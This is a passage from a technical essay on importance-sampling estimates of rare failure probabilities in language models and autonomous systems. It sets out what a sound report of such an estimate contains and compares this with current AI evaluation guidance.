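Angell and colleagues use such estimates to predict the highest risk among new questions. They split 7,725 rewordings into two groups and predict the risks in one from those in the other. The prediction works well, but the risks in both groups come from importance sampling, so this test would not reveal an error common to all the estimates. They also draw plain samples for the rewordings with the highest estimates, and harmful answers appear quickly. This is good evidence that the high estimates are real, but it does not test the low ones.

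Other recent work relies less on a separate proposal model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) generates whole texts with a Markov chain that favours the rare property. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw only from the original model. They use its internal representations to identify unfinished texts that seem more likely to end in the rare event, and repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards them. This removes the mismatch between two models, but it may still give too few draws to failures that begin like ordinary text.

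### Control systems that act over many steps

In driving or flight, a failure often results from a series of disturbances. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses a proposal that depends on the system's current state. At each step, a neural network sets the mean and covariance of a normal distribution, and the method draws the next disturbance from it.

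Their introductory example is a controlled pendulum that fails if it tilts too far to either side. The learned proposal pushes the pendulum further in the direction it is already leaning, so one normal distribution per state is enough to produce both kinds of failure. A proposal that ignored the state and always pushed to the right would miss half of the failures, as in the missed-region example. The learned proposal still has to learn from failures or near-failures that appear during fitting, so it can still miss a kind of failure that never appears then.

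The importance weight is a product over all the steps, as it is over the tokens of a text, so small errors compound quickly. If each step has a single normal disturbance, and the proposal gives it the right mean but only v times the right variance, each step multiplies the mean squared weight by v/√(2v − 1), for v above one half. With v = 0.8 this factor is only 1.03, but over 100 steps it grows to 25. With v = 0.7 the 100-step factor is about 25,000, so 10,000 draws would have an expected effective sample size below one.

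The algorithm returns only a point estimate, whereas Dietrich and colleagues' quadrotor study and Arief and colleagues' certificates for driving tests provide upper bounds. A standard error would be easy to add, since the algorithm already stores the outcome and weight of every simulated run. It computes each run's weight using the proposal that produced the run, then averages the weighted outcomes from all rounds of fitting equally, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

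Delecki and colleagues also train the first proposal to match the real disturbances before fitting begins, so the earliest runs are nearly plain Monte Carlo. These runs could limit the weights if the tester divided the target density by the average density of all the proposals used, which would then act like a defensive mixture. For example, if a tenth of the runs came from the exact target, no weight could exceed 10. This weighting requires no new simulations, but it makes the early weights depend on later proposals, so the standard interval formulas do not directly apply.

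## What a sound report of a failure probability contains

Several of these studies could report more about their uncertainty without running new simulations. The omission is common elsewhere too. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 reports of fairness results gave only a point estimate. With heavy-tailed weights, the standard error tends to be smallest when the estimate is too low, so a report needs both a standard error and figures that help readers judge whether to believe it.

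### The contents and the reason for each

| What to state | Reason |
|---|---|
| Target distribution and definition of a failure | The failure probability has no meaning without them. |
| Proposal, how the tester fitted it, and which failures were known at the time | A proposal fitted to known failures may miss all others. |
| Number of draws, failing draws and pilot draws | The precision of k-hat depends on the failing draws, and a fair comparison with plain sampling includes the pilot. |
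| Estimate on a logarithmic scale, with an interval named by its assumption | Errors by a factor of ten are common, and each kind of interval fails for a different reason. |
| n_f, largest share and k-hat, all for the weighted failures | The ordinary estimate depends on no other draws. |
| Spread between runs, with every run included | The highest run is often the only evidence of large weights. |
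| Share of the target whose weights exceed the largest in the sample | Failures could be hiding there. |
| Lower limit that is valid for any tail | It can show that a system fails too often. |
| Upper limit that does not depend on the proposal | It allows for failures that the proposal never produces. |

The normal interval computed on the logarithmic scale is p̂ · exp(±1.96r), where r is the relative standard error of the estimate p̂. At r = 40% it runs from 0.46p̂ to 2.19p̂, compared with 0.22p̂ to 1.78p̂ on the ordinary scale. This upward shift is in the safer direction, but the interval still uses the same doubtful variance estimate.

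An asymptotic interval, such as the normal one, needs finite variance and enough draws. A moment-bounded interval, such as Catoni's, needs a bound on the variance or another moment, and the tester should explain where that bound comes from. A finite-sample interval, such as the empirical Bernstein or the exact binomial one, needs independent draws and a proven maximum.

The tester can often estimate, without running the system, what share of the target distribution has weights larger than any in the importance sample. To do so, the tester draws a large number of inputs from the target distribution and calculates the fraction whose weights exceed the sample's largest.

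The upper limit will usually come from a separate plain sample and the exact binomial formula, which Kim and colleagues already use where they found no failures. The limit may be far above the estimate, but the tester should still report it, because the gap between the two figures shows how much of the safety claim depends on trusting the proposal distribution.

### Three uncertainties that one interval cannot merge

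Sampling error is the variation between samples from the same proposal. An interval can describe it, and more draws reduce it.

A standard error describes only the failure regions found so far, so it does not account for any that the proposal never reaches. In an example from *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022), the estimate was excellent after about 70 simulations, when the search had found all seven failure regions. The paper warns that the timing of such discoveries can vary greatly from run to run.

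The test's input distribution may also differ from that of actual use. If real inputs in the narrow-proposal example have a mean of 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability is 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵. In the missed-region example, a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1 raises the failure probability from 0.0027 to 0.0064. Even a perfect estimate under the stated target would not reveal these errors. The tester can reweight the same draws to several plausible targets without drawing new samples, but this can make the tail of the weights heavier. With θ = 10/3, the change of mean raises the tail index from 0.70 to 0.73.

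A sound report describes sampling error, unseen failure regions and simulator error separately. Combining them into one interval would require a probability that unseen failure regions exist and another that the simulator is wrong, and the tester can't get either from the draws. Separate statements are also more useful because more draws from the same proposal reduce only the sampling error.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a similar separation for benchmarks. *New Report*, NIST's summary of its 2026 publication AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval is wider for the population, and two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the population. Likewise, Kim and colleagues' failure rates describe single templates,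 not school mathematics as a whole.

### Fixing the rules before the final draws

Suppose a tester makes five runs of 1,000 draws in the narrow-proposal example at θ = 5 and publishes the one with the smallest standard error. By the earlier rough calculation, the normal interval from a single run contains the true value 47% of the time, and only if the run's largest draw is big enough. The run with the smallest standard error is the one whose largest draw is smallest, so its interval contains the true value only if all five intervals do, which happens in about 2% of experiments.

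Before the final draws, the tester should write down the definition of a failure, the number of runs, the sample size or stopping rule, the confidence level, the type of interval and the cut-offs for the diagnostics. A tester who wants to stop early can plan to use a confidence sequence, which allows for early stopping. In *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, Wu and Kawai (2025) classify arbitrary stopping as optional stopping, particularly when the experimenter can resume the simulation later.

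The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends tuning a test on different data from the final evaluation, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. For importance sampling, this means fitting the proposal on pilot draws and estimating from a separate sample, unless the method has a proof that covers reusing the pilot draws. The document also describes preregistration as best practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that a plan improves credibility only if the researchers follow it, and recommends publishing the plan with its version history.

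### When to report an interval

A tester with a proven maximum for the weighted failures can always report a finite-sample interval. For other estimates, these rules seem reasonable:

| Report | Conditions |
|---|---|
| A normal interval, labelled as asymptotic | k-hat plus two of its standard errors is below 0.5, the largest share is below 1%, and the spread between ten runs is at most 1.5 times their median standard error. |
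| Only an order of magnitude | k-hat is below the threshold for the sample size (0.7 at most), and the number of failing draws is at least 100 and exceeds the minimum sample size. |
| "No reliable estimate" | The sample meets neither set of conditions, runs differ by more than a factor of ten, or the plain sample contains a failure with a far larger weight than any failure in the importance sample. |

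The two limits from the first table belong in the report in every case.

The first rule is strict, requiring a k-hat below about 0.35 with 10,000 failing draws and below about 0.26 with 1,000. Vehtari and colleagues accept standard errors for k-hat values up to 0.7, but in Peng's simulations the normal interval had poor coverage at k = 0.67. Stan's documentation advises against trusting the usual standard error once k-hat reaches 0.5, and notes that Pareto smoothing rarely helps above 0.7.

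These cut-offs are judgements, and passing them does not guarantee coverage. Bai and Lam point out that even the simplest such rule is circular. A tester who sees 30 failures in a plain sample may infer that the expected number is about 30, and hence that the normal approximation is adequate, but that inference already relies on an approximation of the same kind.

### Two specimen reports

Both examples below use typical values. In each, the tester chose the proposal in advance and has no proof that other inputs are safe. The spread comes from splitting the 10,000 draws into ten batches.

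| | Narrow proposal, k = 0.7 | Missed region |
|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | Exponential, mean 1 | Normal, mean 0, variance 1 |
| Failures known beforehand | Above 11.513 | Above 3 |
| Proposal | 11.513 plus an exponential variable with mean 0.3 | Normal, mean 3, variance 1 |
| Draws / failing draws | 10,000 / 10,000 | 10,000 / 5,000 |
| Estimate (base-10 logarithm) | 0.97 × 10⁻⁵ (−5.01) | 1.35 × 10⁻³ (−2.87) |
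| 95% normal interval, asymptotic | 0.89 to 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.30 to 1.40 × 10⁻³ |
| n_f | 520 | 2,280 |
| Largest share | 3.2% | 0.08% |
| k-hat | 0.69, standard error 0.10 | Well below 0 |
| Spread between batches / median standard error | 14% / 7% | 6% / 6% |
| Target share with larger weights than the sample | Over 99.99% | 24% |
| 95% lower limit, any tail | 0.73 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Plain draws / failures | 10,000 / 0 | 300 / 0 |
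| 95% upper limit, exact binomial | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻³ |
| Result that would contradict the estimate | Two failures in the next 10,000 plain draws | Any failure below 3 |
| Conclusion | About 10⁻⁵, order of magnitude only | Interval, for failures above 3 only |

From the first specimen, a reader can conclude that the failure probability is at least 0.73 × 10⁻⁵ and at most 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, each with 95% confidence. If there are no failures below 11.513, the probability is probably close to 10⁻⁵. The reader can't conclude that it is below 1.05 × 10⁻⁵, the upper end of the normal interval. With a tail index near 0.7, too many such intervals fail to contain the true value, although this one does contain it.

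The first specimen is also borderline. With new draws from the same proposal, k-hat would exceed 0.7 about 47% of the time, and the rules would then give "no reliable estimate". A reader should therefore look at k-hat and its standard error as well as the conclusion.

The second specimen passes every test of sampling error. A reader can conclude that failures above 3 have a probability of about 0.00135 and that the total failure probability is between 0.0012 and 0.0099. Both are correct, since the true total is 0.0027. But the reader can't conclude that the total is below 0.0014, because nearly a quarter of the target's probability lies where the weights are larger than any in the sample, and the plain sample is too small to rule out many failures there.

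The tester chose 300 plain draws because 300 draws without a failure support an upper limit of 1% on the failure probability. About 44% of plain samples of that size contain no failure. A plain sample of 10,000 would contain about 13 failures below −3. Any one of them would expose the problem, because its weight is more than 60 million times that of any failure in the importance sample. The tester would then discard the importance-sampling estimate and report the plain one.

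### Current guidance on AI evaluation

Recent guidance covers some of these contents, but its authors mostly had ordinary benchmark scores in mind. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A report meets their minimum for uncertainty if it gives a standard error, or a confidence interval with its level. Full credit also requires the number of evaluation runs. By that criterion, the missed-region estimate would get full credit if reported as "0.00135, 95% interval 0.00130 to 0.00140, ten runs", even though 0.00135 is half the true value.

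The more useful parts of STREAM here are the checklist items on which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what would falsify the report's conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. The specimens' row on contradicting results follows these items.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, asks evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, and suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessment. But the document containing this advice excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it doesn't apply to many of the failure probabilities discussed here.

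The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, comes closest to separating the kinds of uncertainty. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its signatories promise evaluations with internal validity, which they may show through adequate sample sizes and repeated runs under different conditions, and external validity, which they may show by documenting how the test differs from real use. These correspond roughly to sampling error and to mismatch between test and use. Repeating a test under different conditions may uncover new failures, but it does not bound the probability of those still unseen.

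### The coefficient of variation in structural reliability

Engineers who estimate the probability that a structure fails have a firmer convention of reporting the coefficient of variation, another name for the relative standard error. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) describes a value below 0.05 as a commonly accepted level. *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) used a stricter threshold, "arbitrarily set to 0.025", for its plain Monte Carlo runs and capped them at ten million draws.

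The convention works well for plain sampling, where a value of 0.05 means about 400 observed failures and 0.025 means about 1,600. With that many failures, the normal approximation is good.

With weighted draws, the same value can be much weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate. In the narrow-proposal example at k = 0.8, the reported coefficient typically reaches 0.05 at about 70,000 draws, when 11% of the mean still lies beyond the typical largest draw. In the missed-region example, it reaches 0.05 after about 1,400 draws, when the estimate is half the true value. Wu and Kawai warn that rules based on relative precision can stop too early when the sample mean is large compared with the sample variance. With heavy-tailed weights, a tester who checks the coefficient after every draw tends to stop at a sample that lacks the largest weights.

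Some engineering papers also include a comparison with an independent reference, which allowed Gao and Karniadakis to detect an error that their runs shared. Someone testing for a very rare failure usually has no such reference, so the separate upper limit is needed.

### Whether such caution leaves anything useful

A decision-maker may object that reports like these are useless. In the first specimen, the best guess is 10⁻⁵ but the upper limit is 30 times higher, so a regulator who relies on the limit may reject a system that is safe enough. Bai and Lam observe that the interval from 0 to 1 is always valid but uninformative, and that an interval for a rare event is meaningful only if it is narrow relative to p. Enough caution eventually widens an interval until it runs from 0 to 1. McCaslin and colleagues likewise want published evaluations to help governments avoid both excessive and insufficient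 caution.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because a limit's usefulness depends on the requirement. The first specimen shows that the system meets a requirement of 10⁻³ but fails one of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The specimen is inconclusive for a requirement of 10⁻⁴, but a new plain sample of 30,000 draws without a failure would show that the system meets it. A system with p = 10⁻⁵ would pass that test 74% of the time. The decision-maker can weigh the effort of taking those draws against the consequences of a wrong decision.

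A tester who reported only the normal interval would avoid the extra draws but, in the missed-region example, would approve the system for a requirement of 0.002 that it does not meet.

The objection is stronger for much rarer failures. When p = 10⁻⁹, getting an upper limit within a factor of three of p takes a billion plain draws without a failure, and few testers can run that many. The others can report a best guess and a valid lower limit, but no useful upper limit unless someone can prove where failures are impossible. The estimate may still help engineers decide which failures to fix first, but it cannot support a claim that the system's failure probability is at most one in a billion.
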